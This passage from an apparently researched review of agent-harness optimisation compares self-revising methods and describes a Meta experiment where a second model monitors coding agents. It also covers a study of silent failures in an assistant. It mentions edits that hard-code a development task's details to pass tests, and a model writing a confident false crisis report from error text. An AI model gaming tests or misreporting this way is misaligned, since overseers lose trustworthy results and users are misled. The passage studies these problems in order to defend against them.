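| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.0 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.8 | 38.9 | 69.2 |

The new method did worse in some cases, which the averages don't show. On the harder AppWorld tasks, for example, DeepSeek scored 84.3% with the new method and 86.3% with GEPA, which revises only prompts. Claude judged whether its own edits met the conditions, and no person reviewed its decision. The final test scores don't depend on that judgment, but they don't show whether the weaker models could have made the same improvements themselves.

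*HarnessBank* (2026) also reports six statistically significant gains on tasks its revising agent never saw. Scores on the training tasks didn't predict which method would do best on the final test, so a team shouldn't choose a harness by how well it handles past failures.

The mixed results may depend on how closely the new tasks resemble the old ones. AppWorld tasks share the same apps, so an agent that learns to log in correctly can use that lesson in many tasks. Command-line tasks vary more, so a lesson from one may not help with the next. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) mixes tasks from five benchmarks in each round of revision to prevent narrow lessons.

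*Vestrum* (2026) instead uses a reviewer to reject edits that hard-code details of the development tasks. The reviewer rejected 5 of 19 proposed edits on one benchmark, and the system improved results on new tasks in all five settings tested. In the refund case, such a reviewer should reject the instruction "Order 48213 costs $40," which would pass a test on the recorded run but help no other customer. The instruction "Copy the refund amount from the price field" might help with other orders.

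### Evidence from production

The best field experiment is *Wink*, from Meta (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which studied coding-agent runs that users had disliked and identified three common problems: departing from instructions, getting stuck in loops, and repeatedly failing to use tools correctly. The team then had a second model check the agent's work at intervals and add advice to its context when it found a problem.

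For 15 days, the system gave advice in half of the live traffic. With advice, 5.07% of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29% without. Engineers stepped in 4.2% less often per session, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. These differences were statistically significant but small, and the experiment didn't measure whether the finished code was correct.

Nanda and colleagues also report that agents recovered 91% of the time after a single piece of advice. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes agents that would have recovered anyway. The researchers saw agents recover without help when advice arrived late. The live comparison is much better evidence of the system's effect.

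*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 failures that automatic checks missed in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of them. In one case, the text of a failed request entered a model's input, and the model wrote a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The main fix was to send error messages to a separate place.

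Wu then reviewed 15 of the incidents. The checks in place beforehand would have fully prevented none of them, while those added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. New silent failures kept appearing at a roughly constant rate, but in different forms. This is only one system, and Wu both ran it and judged the checks, with help from Claude. Still, the findings fit Chronicle's, where a recorded failure made a good test for the same mistake but covered little else.

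Even a test for a past mistake may check nothing. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months because they were running empty code. Wu discovered them after deliberately breaking something that a new check was supposed to protect and seeing the check still pass. An engineer can check the refund limit's test the same way, by removing the limit and confirming that the test fails on the recorded incident.

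No study appears to have shown that agents with explicit state have fewer production failures over time. Wu's system kept detailed records, but it had no similar system without them for comparison. Meta's experiment tested advice given during a run, and both groups had the same kind of trace. Comparing failure counts before and after a company improves its records could also mislead, because engineers with better records will probably notice more failures.
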